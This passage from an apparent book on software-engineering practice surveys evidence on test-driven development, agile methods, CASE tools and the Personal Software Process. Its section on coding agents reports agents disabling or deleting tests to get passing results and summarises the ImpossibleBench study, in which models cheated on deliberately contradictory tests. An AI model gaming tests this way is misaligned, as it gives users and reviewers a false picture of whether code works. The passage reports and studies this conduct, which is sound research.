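| Microsoft, Visual Studio | 9% |

Managers estimated that TDD had added 15 to 35 per cent to initial development time, which they expected to recover through cheaper maintenance. The reductions in faults are large, but nobody assigned the teams at random, and a team that volunteers for a demanding method may be more careful in other ways. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of writing tests first from that of having many tests. The same problem arises in *A Longitudinal Study of the Use of a Test-Driven Development Practice*, in which Sanchez, Williams and Maximilien followed an IBM team that used TDD for five years and ten releases, with lasting improvements in quality. The team worked from a design and wrote its tests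 "before or while" it wrote the code, so even this long-term user of TDD did not always write the test first.

Fucci and colleagues tried to separate the ingredients. They recorded 39 professionals at a security company and an online entertainment company during week-long courses on testing, in which the participants solved programming tasks both test-first and test-last. From 82 recordings, the researchers measured how long each person's cycles were, how much their length varied, how often the test came first and how much of the work was refactoring. They scored the correctness of each solution with their own hidden-from-view criteria, a set of acceptance tests. The model that best explained the scores was

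quality = 77.7 − 0.34g − 0.43u − 0.25r

Here g is the typical length of a cycle in minutes, u is the variation in that length, and r is the percentage of refactoring. Shortening the cycles from 50 minutes to 8 would add about 14 points out of 100. The equation leaves out the order in which tests and code were written, because including it did not improve the model enough to justify the added complexity. It dropped out of the productivity model as well.

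A programmer could therefore get much of the benefit by working in short, steady steps and writing each test straight after the code. But the model accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in quality, and the effect of steadiness might be due to chance. The participants had just learned TDD and wrote the test first in only a third of their cycles on average, so the study provides little evidence about experts who nearly always do. The tasks took at most about five hours, which is too short to show whether test-first code is easier to change a year later.

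The negative effect of refactoring is odd, since refactoring is meant to improve code. Fucci and colleagues suspect that people were adding new, untested features while they refactored. A closer look at how beginners work makes this plausible. In *Results from an Ethnographically-informed Study in the Context of Test Driven Development*, by Romano, Fucci and colleagues, an observer sat with pairs of programmers, 14 graduate students and six professionals in all, while they added a concert itinerary to an existing music program. Each pair worked for about three hours.

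The pairs liked making a test pass but found it demotivating to write one for code that did not exist. They usually planned the code in their heads, then wrote a test to fit the plan. Once the test passed, they considered the job done and often skipped refactoring. One programmer objected, "If I refactor it now it is going to take forever." An average test-first cycle took 30 minutes rather than five. In *Findings from a multi-method study on test-driven development*, Romano, Fucci and colleagues (2017) later found that editor recordings also showed too little refactoring.

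These people were new to TDD and were working on a program that had no tests, which made it hard to start. The few strict users of TDD in the WatchDog study spent most of their TDD activity on refactoring, perhaps because they had to maintain their code afterwards. Most beginners, though, seem to practise only the most rewarding step of TDD. Both groups in an experiment that compares "TDD" with test-last work may therefore be doing much the same thing, which helps to explain why the results of such experiments conflict.

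### Costs today, benefits next year

Suppose a task takes five days, and writing tests would add one more. The programmer spends that extra day immediately, often with a deadline close. The tests might save three days of searching for a fault months later, so they are worth writing if the chance of such a fault is more than one in three. But the programmer rarely sees that benefit, because the fault may never occur, and if it does, a colleague may be the one who saves the time. A programmer who skips the tests once usually suffers no visible harm, which makes it easier to skip them again.

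Bland describes the same problem at Google, where some engineers worried that writing tests would take time away from the new code that would get them promoted. The benefits also depend on team size. He thinks two people might manage without unit tests, but twenty would have a harder time because the features and the communication between developers become more complex.

A team can correct this imbalance for tests in general. Under a rule like the web server team's, skipping tests has an immediate penalty because the change is rejected. The green bar gives developers part of the reward sooner. And as Bender points out, each finished test adds to a shared set that everyone on the team can run.

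Writing the test first has much less to help it spread. Programmers have to do the hardest thinking at the start, when they may not yet know what the function should look like. Beller and colleagues add that some software, such as graphical interfaces, is awkward to write this way, and that the conflicting research gives nobody a strong reason to persist. They doubt that ignorance is the main obstacle, since books, videos and recommended university curricula all cover TDD. Colleagues who review the finished code cannot tell whether its author followed the TDD cycle, so they can't praise the habit or object when it lapses.

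### Tests and coding agents

Coding agents can take over the immediate work of writing tests from developers. An agent can write twenty tests in a minute and does not get bored, and it needs a way to check whether its code works. In April 2025, Anthropic's guide to its agent Claude Code recommended a test-first routine. The user asks for tests from a list of expected inputs and outputs, has the agent confirm that they fail, commits them, and then asks for code that passes them without changing the tests. Beck described giving agents similar instructions in 2025. He kept a list of planned tests and told the agent to write the next one and add only enough code to make it pass.

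Beck also watched for agents that disabled or deleted tests to get a passing result. Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini measured a related problem in *ImpossibleBench* in 2025. They altered the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by violating the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5, a leading model at the time, passed most of the tasks in one version. Hiding the tests from the agents almost eliminated the cheating, but it removed the feedback that makes test-first work useful to them. Newer models may behave differently, but passing tests are weaker evidence that code works when the same agent can edit both the code and the tests.

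Even an honest agent can misread the request. If it believes that the theatre's fee applies to orders of exactly 50, it may write a wrong test and matching code, and the test will pass. Writing the test first does not prevent this unless a person reads the test before the agent continues. But an agent's log usually preserves the sequence of edits and test runs, so a reviewer can check whether the agent followed the cycle, which is rarely possible with a human colleague. The person giving the instruction only has to decide what the program should do and recognise a wrong test, not keep up the habit of writing tests first.

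## Agile methods

Extreme Programming (XP), the agile method that popularised test-driven development, also covers how a team plans its work and shares its code. Scrum, another agile method, sets out how a team should plan and meet but lets the team decide how to write the code. Both date from the 1990s. Scrum's meetings became routine in most of the software industry, while XP's most demanding practices stayed uncommon.

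### Two weeks under each method

Kent Beck developed XP on a payroll project at the car maker Chrysler. Suppose six programmers are using it to add seat selection to the theatre's website. A representative of the theatre sits with them and writes each wanted feature, such as "show the free seats on a plan", on a card. The programmers estimate how long each feature will take, and the representative picks enough cards to fill two weeks. In XP, this is called the planning game.

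The programmers then write all their code in pairs, starting with the tests, and merge it into the shared version several times a day. Any pair may change any part of the program, and nobody regularly works more than about 40 hours a week. *What Makes Agile Software Development Agile?* (Kuhrmann, Tell and colleagues, 2021) quotes Beck as saying he wanted to "crank up all the knobs to 10" on the practices he thought essential and drop the rest. If code review helps, for example, XP has a colleague sit beside the author and review the code all day.

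Ken Schwaber and Jeff Sutherland presented Scrum in 1995. A Product Owner keeps an ordered list of wanted work, and the team works through it in Sprints, cycles of a month or less, often two weeks. The official guide (Scrum Guides, 2017) prescribes four events. In Sprint Planning, the team chooses items from the list and agrees on a goal. In the Daily Scrum, a 15-minute meeting, it checks progress towards that goal. In the Sprint Review, at the end of the Sprint, the team shows the finished work to the people who asked for it. It then discusses how it works together in the Retrospective. A Scrum Master helps everyone follow the method and deals with obstacles.

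Scrum allows but does not require pair programming and writing tests first. A team whose members work alone and write untested code can still hold all four Scrum events, so a company can adopt Scrum without changing how its programmers write code.

### The Manifesto and the waterfall

In February 2001, seventeen people met at the Snowbird ski resort in Utah. According to the Agile Manifesto's *History*, they represented XP, Scrum, Crystal, Feature-Driven Development and several other methods, and shared a dislike of heavyweight processes driven by documents. Fowler (2006) recalls in *Writing The Agile Manifesto* that people had been calling these methods "lightweight". The group chose "agile" instead. Their Manifesto for Agile Software Development ranked people and the way they work together above processes and tools, software that works above thorough documentation, cooperation with customers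 above bargaining over contracts, and adapting to change above keeping to a plan. Because the manifesto prescribed no practices, supporters of rival methods could all sign it, and managers could call almost any project agile.

In the common account, agile methods replaced the "waterfall", in which a team finishes the requirements before the design, the design before the code, and the code before the testing. The American engineer Winston Royce, who is commonly credited with inventing the waterfall, drew such a sequence in a 1970 paper, but he warned that following it straight through was risky and recommended returning to earlier steps and building a trial version first. Royce never used the word "waterfall", which Bell and Thayer introduced in 1976, although Kuhrmann and colleagues credit it to Boehm.

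Some agile advocates have replaced this account with another, in which Royce championed iterative development and careless readers misunderstood him. In *Who's Afraid of The Big Bad Waterfall?*, Laurent Bossavit disputes both accounts. Royce proposed a single trial version to prepare for one large project, which is very different from delivering software every two weeks.

Iterative development also predates 2001. *Iterative and incremental developments* (Larman and Basili, 2003) traces it to the mid-1950s and describes large projects that used it successfully in the decades since. But in 1985 the US Department of Defense issued a standard, DOD-STD-2167, that encouraged contractors to work in sequence, and other organisations copied it. Derek Jones, in a comment on Graham's *The Cataract of Software Delivery* (2024), cites Larman and Basili's report that the standard's main author came to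 regret its strictness.

Practice in commercial firms varied more than the standard suggests. Klünder, Hebig and colleagues (2019), in *Catching up with Method and Process Practice*, cite a survey in which about 35 per cent of developers used the classic waterfall. Scrum Inc.'s *How The Agile Manifesto Came To Be* names a different opponent, the Rational Unified Process, which was iterative but had accumulated a great many roles and documents. And many large companies followed no method closely, according to Murphy, Bird and colleagues (2013), in *Have Agile Techniques been the Silver Bullet for Software Development at Microsoft?*

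### How Scrum overtook XP

At first, agile methods spread through books, magazines and word of mouth. Fowler and Highsmith's *The Agile Manifesto* (2001) lists recent coverage in several programming journals and even *The Economist*. The Agile Alliance, a membership organisation that grew out of the Snowbird meeting, says adoption was grassroots before it became mainstream. Consultants and annual conferences spread the methods further.

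XP was at first more widely adopted than Scrum. In a 2006 survey by the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, *What Agile Stuff Are We Actually Doing?*, 954 respondents reported that their organisation had adopted XP and 460 reported Scrum. In 2019, according to the *14th annual State of Agile report*, 58 per cent of respondents mainly used Scrum, another 18 per cent combined it with XP or with Kanban, a method that limits how much work is in progress at once, and 1 per cent used XP alone. The two surveys reached different people, but that cannot fully explain so large a reversal.

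Scrum was easier to sell. According to Analytics Insight's *Top Scrum Certifications (2026)*, a person can become a Certified ScrumMaster by taking a two-day course and passing a simple exam, and must renew the certificate every two years. Managers can pay for the certificate, recruiters can look for it, and "Scrum Master" became a job title. Writing tests first and working well with a partner take longer to learn and are harder to prove on a CV.

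Scrum Alliance (2026), the non-profit behind the Certified ScrumMaster courses, announced in June 2026 that people had earned two million of its credentials, including short microcredentials. Scrum.org, a rival that Schwaber founded, had issued more than 1,149,000 certificates by December 2025, according to its *Professional Scrum Certified Count*. These included 739,509 for the basic Scrum Master exam, 256,457 for the basic Product Owner exam and only 23,188 for developers. One person can hold several certificates, and the exams test knowledge of Scrum, not whether a team follows it.

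Planning software also helped agile methods spread. In the 2019 survey, 67 per cent of respondents used Jira, which gives a team a ready-made backlog and a board for its current Sprint. Teams that used it therefore had part of Scrum by default, though a manager can also use the board just to hand out tasks.

Governments also began to require iterative development, which they had once discouraged. From 2014, the British government's service standard told teams building new public digital services to use agile methods. In 2020, the US Department of Defense, whose 1985 standard had favoured the waterfall model, introduced a route for buying software that requires projects to deliver new capabilities at least once a year.

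### The practices teams took up

The annual State of Agile survey is the best-known source on what agile teams do. It comes from Digital.ai, formerly VersionOne, which sells software for planning agile projects. The 2019 edition had 1,121 respondents. Only 14 per cent were the company's customers, but 39 per cent were Scrum Masters or internal coaches, whose jobs depended on agile methods.

| Practice | Respondents reporting it, 2019 |
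|---|---|
| Daily stand-up meeting | 85% |
| Retrospective | 81% |
| Unit testing | 67% |
| Short iterations | 64% |
| Continuous integration | 55% |
| Pair programming | 31% |
| Test-driven development | 30% |

Such respondents probably exaggerate how agile the industry is, which makes the low figures for pair programming and TDD more convincing. Even those figures may be too high, since a respondent could report a practice that only a few colleagues used. The recordings of programmers' editors showed that TDD was much rarer than its users believed.

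Pair programming ranked low in surveys by people with no commercial interest in the results. *A Survey of Software Engineering Practices in Turkey (extended version)* (2014) found it was by far the least popular development practice. In *Technical debt and agile software development practices and processes* (2021), practitioners most often used coding standards, continuous integration, a 40-hour week and open offices, and least often used the planning game, pair programming and an on-site customer.

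Murphy and colleagues tracked the adoption of agile techniques at Microsoft through five surveys of 1,969 people in total. The share using these techniques rose from 34 per cent in 2006 to 57 per cent in 2012, with most of the increase in the first year. Agile and non-agile staff worked in similar ways, except that stand-up meetings were 48 percentage points more common among agile staff. Code reviews, unit tests and automatic builds, which Microsoft supported with tools, were slightly more common among non-agile staff. The use of test-driven development declined among developers. One engineer said in an interview, "We are not an agile team", but then agreed that the team "strived for agility".

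Stand-ups spread much further than pair programming. Another interviewee had expected pairing to be among the easier practices to adopt, because two people can start without persuading the rest of the team, whereas a stand-up needs everyone. Stand-ups probably spread further because they require so little of each person. A daily 15-minute meeting takes each programmer two and a half hours over two weeks, while full-time pairing changes every hour of the working day. Microsoft also ranked employees against their own teammates, and developers complained that this discouraged them from spending time on a colleague's code.

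### Agile teams inside yearly plans

Most companies also kept some of their earlier practices. The HELENA survey, which 75 researchers and practitioners ran in 2017, asked about both old and new methods. Klünder and colleagues analysed 732 of the answers and found that 76.8 per cent came from people who combined several methods into a hybrid.

| Method | Used at all | Of these, often or always | Often or always, among all hybrid users |
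|---|---|---|---|
| Scrum | 84.7% | 69.3% | 59% |
| Classic waterfall | 60.5% | 36.2% | 22% |
| Extreme Programming | 52.8% | 23.9% | 13% |

*What are Hybrid Development Methods Made Of?* (Tell, Klünder et al., 2019) found 380 people in the same survey who combined Scrum with the waterfall. Dave West, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, had named this mixture "Water-Scrum-Fall" in 2011. Suppose the theatre's owners decide each October which features to add to the website in the coming year, including seat selection and gift cards, and allow releases only in June and December. The programmers work in two-week Sprints in between. If they learn in February that hardly anyone wants gift cards, the Product Owner can postpone the work but not drop it, because the owners have already promised and budgeted for it. Customers also wait months to try each finished feature, so the team gets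 feedback from its own meetings but little from the people who buy tickets.

There can be good reasons for such an arrangement. Some HELENA respondents had to fit in with a client's process, and a hospital or an airline can't safely install new software every fortnight. Others were less content. One wrote, "We make appearances of following process and procedures", and complained that the process had been designed by committees who did not have to deliver anything. Kuhrmann and colleagues found that only about 15 per cent of 556 respondents worked in one consistent style throughout a project, whether agile, traditional or balanced. Coding and testing leaned towards agile, while risk management stayed traditional. The researchers recruited all these respondents through their own contacts, conferences and mailing lists, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry.

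### Do the methods work?

In *Empirical Studies of Agile Software Development* (2008), Tore Dybå and Torgeir Dingsøyr narrowed nearly 2,000 publications to 36 empirical studies and judged the overall strength of the evidence to be very low. Most studies described a single project or asked participants for their opinions. Teams also adopt different parts of a method, so it was hard to know what each study had tested.

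*Exploring Extreme Programming in Context* (2004), by Lucas Layman, Laurie Williams and Lynn Cunningham, compared two releases of the same product by a small team at Sabre Airline Solutions, one from just before the team adopted XP and one from about two years later. Productivity was 50 per cent higher in the later release. Quality, measured by defect density, improved by 65 per cent before release and by 35 per cent after it. But there was no comparison team, and the programmers had two more years' experience with the product. Three Microsoft teams that added nine engineering practices to Scrum also improved their quality, productivity and estimates, but these results don't show how much the Scrum meetings contributed.

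In pair programming, one partner types while the other looks for mistakes and thinks ahead, and they swap roles often. In a 1999 experiment at the University of Utah, pairs of students wrote programs with about 15 per cent fewer defects than students working alone, but took about 15 per cent more time, counting both partners' hours. This became a popular argument for pairing because the extra time seemed small compared with the benefit.

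A larger experiment by Erik Arisholm and colleagues in 2007 was less encouraging. They hired 295 professional Java consultants for a day and had 98 pairs and 99 individuals change one of two versions of a program. The pairs needed 84 per cent more person-hours to complete the tasks correctly. Overall, they were not significantly faster or more likely to produce correct solutions. On the more complex version, however, pairs produced 48 per cent more correct solutions, and most of the benefit went to junior programmers.

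In 2009, Jo Hannay and colleagues combined 18 such studies and found that pairs produced slightly better work and finished sooner, but used more hours in total. They also saw signs that unfavourable results had gone unpublished. The evidence is stronger for pairing on a difficult task with an inexperienced programmer than for XP's rule of pairing all day. The studies provide little evidence on one long-term benefit that advocates claim, that a second person understands the code when its author leaves.

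### Dilution or adaptation

Several signatories of the Manifesto came to dislike what companies did with it. In his 2009 post *Flaccid Scrum*, Martin Fowler described teams that adopted Scrum without technical practices and slowed down within months because their code had become a mess. Dave Thomas wrote in 2014 that the word "agile" had lost its meaning, and Ron Jeffries advised developers in 2018 to abandon methods imposed under that name. Even Scaled Agile, which sells a framework for coordinating many agile teams, has written of "the 'industry' of Agile".

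Fowler's objection is the most specific, because it explains how a missing practice can damage the ones that remain. Suppose a team finishes four features every two weeks and checks each by hand in 15 minutes. It also has to recheck the old features to be sure that nothing has broken. After a year of 26 cycles, there are 104 features, and checking them all takes 26 hours per cycle. The team then either adds features more slowly or stops checking. Automated tests would keep the short cycles practical. One of Murphy and colleagues' interviewees likewise recommended starting with TDD, pairing, refactoring and retrospectives, and said that teams that began with Scrum planning ran into the same problems after three and six months.

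However, organisations have always altered what they adopt. IBM's customers took only parts of its structured programming package, and Rogers found that schools that had reshaped an innovation were less likely to abandon it. Tell and colleagues ask what it means for a team to use Scrum "when no-one does it by the book". They found that hybrid methods had a stable core of code reviews, coding standards and release planning, all decades old. They advise teachers to concentrate on practices rather than branded methods.

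Klünder and colleagues asked people how well their hybrid method met its goals. Those who had both planned the combination and adjusted it from experience rated it at 70 per cent on average, against 65 per cent for everyone else. Those who deliberately departed from company policy gave an average of 64 per cent, against 67 per cent for those who did not. The differences are small and people were rating their own methods, but the results suggest that changing a process openly is better than quietly ignoring it. They don't address Fowler's argument, since a team may be satisfied with its process while its code deteriorates.

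### Scrum and coding agents

Scrum roles have become somewhat less secure. In January 2023, the American bank Capital One cut more than 1,100 jobs in its agile job family and gave the work to engineers and product managers. One bank doesn't establish a trend, and the usual figures are a poor way to detect one. Certificate counts are cumulative, so they would keep rising even if companies stopped hiring Scrum Masters.

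The State of Agile surveys don't settle the question either. In the *17th State of Agile Report* of January 2024, 71 per cent of 788 respondents used agile methods to develop software, and only 11 per cent were "very satisfied" with them. The 2019 survey found that 95 per cent of respondents' organisations practised agile, but it asked about whole organisations, so the two figures do not measure a decline. According to Scrum.org's article on the *18th State of Agile Report* (2025), Digital.ai did not ask which methods teams used, for the first time, and wrote mostly about AI. Knowles (2025), in *AI-driven software delivery reshapes Agile practices worldwide*, reports that this survey had nearly 350 respondents, mainly coaches and consultants in very large organisations. Forrester (2025), which sells its own report on the subject, concluded that agile was still relevant.

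Organisations that sell certificates have adjusted their products. Scrum.org added an AI certificate for Product Owners in June 2025, and 883 people had earned it by December. Scrum Alliance's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) presents agility as a skill for all employees rather than a specialist role, which would also widen the market for its courses if demand for Scrum Masters fell.

Coding agents can make a two-week cycle too long. If an agent finishes in an hour a feature that used to take three days, a team can complete two weeks of planned work on the first afternoon. In July 2025, Amazon Web Services, which sells coding agents, proposed replacing Sprints with "bolts" that last hours or days. Under its proposal, the AI drafts requirements and plans, and the whole team meets to question and correct them. Many developers now also write a detailed specification before an agent begins. François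 Zaninotto criticised this as a return to waterfall development in *Spec-Driven Development: The Waterfall Strikes Back* (2025). The comparison is fair if a team writes all its specifications months ahead, but less so if it specifies one feature in the morning and tries it that afternoon.

So far, these are proposals and individual teams' experiences, and they do not show how many teams have given up their daily meeting. Pair programming may change sooner. An agent can type, look for mistakes and suggest the next step, as a human partner would, without a second salary. That removes much of the expense that kept pairing rare, but it leaves the team with one person who knows the code instead of two.

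## CASE tools and the Personal Software Process

Computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools and the Personal Software Process (PSP), in which programmers log their own time and mistakes, change most of a developer's working day, while Scrum's meetings do not. Companies paid for the tools and the PSP courses, but many developers soon went back to their old ways of working.

### From diagram to code

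Suppose the theatre wants a new booking system in 1990, and its analyst uses a CASE tool. She draws boxes for customers, orders and tickets, and joins them with lines to show that a customer can place many orders and an order can contain many tickets. In a second diagram, she shows how data pass from one step to the next. The tool stores both diagrams in a central database and checks them against each other. If the step "print ticket" needs a seat number that no earlier step supplies, the tool reports the error before anybody has written code. It can then generate parts of the system, such as this database table:

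```
create table ticket (
    ticket_no  integer primary key,
    order_no   integer references orders,
    seat       char(4),
    price      decimal(6,2)
)
```

Banker and Kauffman (1991) explain in *Reuse and Productivity in Computer-Aided Software Engineering* that "upper" CASE tools supported the early stages of a project and "lower" CASE tools supported coding and testing. Integrated CASE tools covered both. Their vendors promised that staff would maintain the design instead of the code. If a theatre changed its booking fee, the analyst would update the design and regenerate the program. This works only if nobody edits the generated code by hand. Otherwise, regenerating the program overwrites the edit, or the team stops regenerating it and the diagrams go out of date.

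The promise appealed to managers because demand for software was growing and skilled developers were scarce. An often-quoted estimate put worldwide CASE sales at 4.8 billion dollars in 1990 and about 12 billion in 1995, though such totals depend on which products count as CASE. British Gas made one of the largest commitments of the time when it chose Texas Instruments' Information Engineering Facility, and two of its regions set out to rewrite all their corporate systems. By 1991 the company was reviewing the projects, which were reportedly too ambitious and had run into weaknesses in the tool, including poor version control. In *The Future of System Development Tools* (1990), the consultancy Butler Cox had predicted considerable benefits from integrated CASE but advised its members to move to it slowly because of the cost and risk.

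Some companies did benefit from CASE tools. Banker and Kauffman studied 20 projects at a large investment bank and found that productivity had risen roughly tenfold, largely because developers reused existing components. But the bank had made reuse central to its software strategy, whereas a company that bought a tool to design one new system would have had little to reuse.

### The 70 per cent claim

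The best-known statistic about CASE comes from Kemerer's 1992 article on unused tools. He wrote that one year after introduction, 70 per cent of CASE tools and techniques had no users, 25 per cent had users in only one group, and 5 per cent were in wide use, though not to capacity. The 70 per cent refers to tools that nobody ever used, but people often retell it as a claim that most buyers abandoned their tools within a year.

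He attributed the figure only to "one study", and the reference at the end of the paragraph is to his own 1991 working paper. Readers of the article therefore can't tell who took part in the study, how many there were, or whether "tools and techniques" means products, copies or methods. The same paragraph does include sample sizes for two other surveys. In one, of 63 leading organisations, only 24 per cent used CASE at all. In the other, of more than 200, fewer than a quarter of the staff used front-end tools.

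*Promise and problems* (Howard and Rai, 1993) provides firmer evidence for the general point. Howard and Rai wrote to 2,740 information systems departments in the United States and found that firms had bought CASE very widely but seldom used it every day. MacDonell (1993) surveyed just over 750 organisations and found a high degree of "product penetration", but this does not necessarily contradict the earlier finding. The survey covered CASE tools as well as fourth-generation languages, which let programmers describe a report or screen without spelling out every step. A product can also be present in most organisations without many people using it.

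### Slower first, faster later

According to Kemerer, managers misjudged the learning curve by expecting a new tool to make no difference at first and then to help. Research by W. Bruce Chew and colleagues at more than 60 sites suggested that the first projects with a new technology usually go worse than projects with the old one.

The trade publication *CASE Outlook* advised managers to expect half the usual productivity for six months, normal productivity for the next six, and a gain of 30 to 50 per cent after that. A team that normally finishes 10 features a month would lose 30 features in the first six months, then start making them up after a year, at 3 to 5 a month. It would break even 18 to 22 months after starting, without counting the price of the tool. A manager who reviewed the purchase after one year would see a loss of 30 features.

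Other predictions ranged from six months to more than two years just to get back to the old level, while over a third of the users of lower CASE tools in one survey claimed full proficiency within two months. Nobody had published measurements that could settle the matter. Kemerer proposed adapting a model from manufacturing, in which each doubling of output reduces the unit cost to 80 per cent of what it was:

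C(n) = C(1) × n^(−0.322)

Here C(n) is the cost of the nth project. Suppose the first project with the tool costs 50 per cent more than it would have under the old method. The second then costs 20 per cent more, the third 5 per cent more, and the fourth 4 per cent less. Integrated tools were most useful for large systems, which a firm might begin only every year or two, so the fourth project could be five years away. By then, some of the people who had learned from the first would have left. Kemerer warned that manufacturers had developed such models for nearly identical products, such as aircraft, and that software projects differ much more.

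Staff also had to learn both the tool and the design method behind it. The theatre's analyst could learn the menus in a week and still not know which boxes to draw. Some advisers therefore told firms to master the method before buying the tool.

Iivari (1995) complained that all the research on the effectiveness of CASE relied on people's perceptions, although Banker and Kauffman's project data seem to be an exception. In *Why Are CASE Tools Not Used?* (1996), he found that developers used the tools more if they saw an advantage over their existing methods and had management's support. They used them less if they felt that use was voluntary, which suggests that many did not think the tools were worth the effort.

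### Measuring the gap

Fichman and Kemerer measured the gap between acquiring an innovation and using it regularly (the assimilation gap) for CASE tools, fourth-generation languages and relational databases. They based the measure on the difference between the cumulative acquisition and deployment curves, and developed tests for whether two gaps differed significantly and whether a single gap was large enough to matter.

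Suppose 100 firms can buy tool A, tool B or both, and the two tools happen to sell equally well:

| Year | Firms that have bought each tool | Firms using A | Firms using B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 12 | 3 |
| 3 | 45 | 32 | 6 |
| 4 | 60 | 50 | 9 |
| 5 | 70 | 62 | 12 |

A simple measure of the gap is the total number of buyers who were not yet users in each year, divided by the total number of buyers:

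gap = Σ(bought − using) / Σ bought

For A this is 52/210, or 25 per cent, because most buyers start using the tool within about a year. For B it is 180/210, or 86 per cent. Fichman and Kemerer found smaller gaps for relational databases and fourth-generation languages than for CASE, though the smaller gaps were still statistically significant.

In year 4, tools A and B have the same sales figures, with 60 customers each and a steep curve, so a forecast based on sales would predict that either could become standard. But the benefits of choosing a popular tool come mostly from its users, because firms can recruit people with experience of it and users write down solutions to common problems. Only nine of B's customers produce these benefits. The others also have little reason to pay for upgrades, which makes the vendor more likely to drop the product. Pfleeger notes that some organisations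 had supplied developers with CASE tools that were no longer on the market by 1999.

The sales figures were not always reliable. KnowledgeWare made the Information Engineering Workbench, one of the best-known integrated tools. In 1999 the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that the company had inflated its 1994 results with sales that customers did not have to pay for.

A wide gap between how many firms buy an innovation and how many use it may still close. Mithani and Ravichandran (2010), in *Population Firm Interaction and the Dynamics of Assimilation Gap*, simulated firms that buy an innovation because others have bought it. In the simulation, the gap widened at first, then narrowed as knowledge spread and late starters learned to use what they owned. It peaked later for complex innovations, so an early measurement could make a slow success look like a failure.

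CASE showed little sign of such a recovery. Pfleeger cites a 1998 survey by Glass and Howard of 2,600 information systems practitioners, mostly managers, which found little interest in the tools. Pfleeger also cites Yourdon, who reported a steady decline that same year. Some people had found the tools useful, since 8 of the 44 respondents in Zelkowitz's 1995 survey named them.

### Where models still produce code

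The idea of generating programs from designs returned after 2000 as model-driven engineering. A tool generates code from a model, which is a precise description drawn as a diagram or written in a small specialised language. For *The State of Practice in Model-Driven Engineering* (2014), Jon Whittle, John Hutchinson and Mark Rouncefield surveyed 450 practitioners and interviewed 22 more. They concluded that model-driven engineering might be more widespread than people thought, but that developers usually generated only key parts of a system, often from a language designed for one narrow kind of product.

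The interviews also suggested that projects started by developers did better than those imposed by senior managers. Iivari had found that people used CASE tools more when they had less choice, but compulsion can increase use without making the project succeed. In an earlier paper on three of the companies, the same researchers stressed gradual introduction and a good fit with existing processes. The researchers had looked for interviewees who worked with models, so they probably heard less from firms that had given up.

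Control software suits this approach particularly well. An engineer who wants to keep the theatre at a steady temperature might draw:

```
wanted temperature - measured temperature
    --> multiply by a constant
    --> limit to between 0 and 100
    --> heating valve, per cent open
```

Engineers drew block diagrams like these long before they had computers, so they do not have to learn a new way of thinking. With a tool such as Simulink, the engineer can run the diagram against a simulated building, adjust the constant, and generate C code for the controller. Car makers produce engine-control software this way, and Airbus has used a similar tool, SCADE, for flight controls. The theatre's booking staff have no shared notation of this kind. Much of their system consists of exceptions, such as refunds for a cancelled matinee, and drawing a diagram that includes every exception takes about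 as much work as writing the code.

### Logging time and defects

Watts Humphrey of the Software Engineering Institute introduced the PSP in a 1995 textbook. He had earlier led work on the institute's Capability Maturity Model, which rates whole organisations on 18 areas of practice, and he wanted to bring the same discipline to individuals. Ferguson, Humphrey and colleagues counted 12 of these areas that an engineer could practise alone with the PSP.

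A PSP programmer divides the work into phases, such as design, coding, review and testing, and writes down when each one starts and stops. Every defect gets its own entry. If the programmer of the theatre's booking fee types ">" instead of ">=", the logs might contain:

| Log | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Coding, 9:00 to 9:50, interrupted for 10 minutes, 40 minutes of work |
| Time | Testing, 9:50 to 10:10, no interruptions, 20 minutes of work |
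| Defect | Wrong comparison, introduced in coding, found in testing, 6 minutes to fix |

After finishing the program, the programmer compares the totals with the original plan. Someone who often gets comparisons wrong in code can add them to a personal review checklist, and past times provide a basis for the next estimate. Johnson and Disney (1998) name fewer defects and better estimates as the method's two main goals in *The personal software process*.

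Koch, in *Personal Quality Management with the Personal Software Process*, calls the training a boot camp, with about 40 hours of classes, 10 programming assignments and three data-analysis exercises. Koch also cites a Software Engineering Institute study of 298 students. Between the first and last assignments, the number of defects they caught before testing rose more than fivefold. In one university course, the average error in estimating how long a program would take fell from about 80 per cent to about 30 per cent, and the record-keeping hardly reduced productivity.

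These are large improvements, but the course introduced formal reviews only partway through, so students were bound to find more defects before testing once they had to look for them. They also gained practice from writing ten programs, and the figures came from logs they kept themselves.

### Errors in the logs

Philip Johnson and Anne Disney, who used the PSP at the University of Hawaii, came to doubt such logs. They built a program to automate the method's calculations, then checked 89 projects that ten people had completed by hand on a course. They found 1,539 errors, about 17 per project. Ninety of these were impossible combinations of data. According to a later review, about 5 per cent of the data were incorrect, but correcting the errors as far as possible significantly changed some of the most important measures.

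One of these was yield, the percentage of defects that a programmer removes before first compiling the program. If a programmer introduces ten defects, finds four while reviewing the code before compiling and finds the other six later, the yield is 40 per cent. If the programmer gets tired of logging and leaves out three of the later defects, the recorded yield rises to 4/7, or 57 per cent, even though the programming is no better.

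Johnson and Disney recommended judging the PSP's effects by outside measures, such as the faults other people find in the finished program. They did not show that the PSP fails to improve programmers' work. Ferguson and colleagues reported favourable results from three industrial cases, though Humphrey was one of the writers, and other writers worked for companies that had adopted the method.

### After the course

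*Beyond the Personal Software Process* (2003), from Johnson's group, reports little evidence that many students kept using the PSP once nobody required it. The group blamed the time it took to collect and analyse the data, and the constant switching between programming and recording. A programmer tracing a fault through three files has to keep the details in mind, and can easily forget them when stopping to log the fault.

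To automate record-keeping, the Hawaii group first built a system called LEAP. It made the records easier to keep and analyse, but users still had to stop and enter data. Its successor, Hackystat, collected data through sensors in the editor and other tools, so programmers did not have to record anything, although the data were different. A sensor can record that someone edited a file for 20 minutes and then ran a test, but not whether the person was designing a feature or repairing one, or whether a fault began as a design mistake. Johnson (2013), in *Searching under the Streetlight for Useful Software Analytics*, describes this as a trade-off between data that are easy to obtain and richer data that take more effort.

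Automatic collection also created a privacy problem, because an employer might read the records. And the effort Hackystat removed was probably part of why the PSP worked. Programmers who have to classify each mistake must think about how they made it, but they can easily ignore an automatically generated chart.

Engineers often returned from the course to managers who did not know what the logs were for and colleagues who did not keep them, and many stopped keeping their own. To give them support, Humphrey developed the Team Software Process, in which a trained coach helps a team plan its project from its members' own data. The team compares its progress with the plan every week, so if one member skips an entry, the plan the others are using is incomplete.

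A programmer who uses the PSP alone has no such reminder. If the log stays empty for a week, the program still runs and nobody else's work suffers, whereas colleagues who needed the programmer's code would ask where it was after a week without commits.

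## Formal verification

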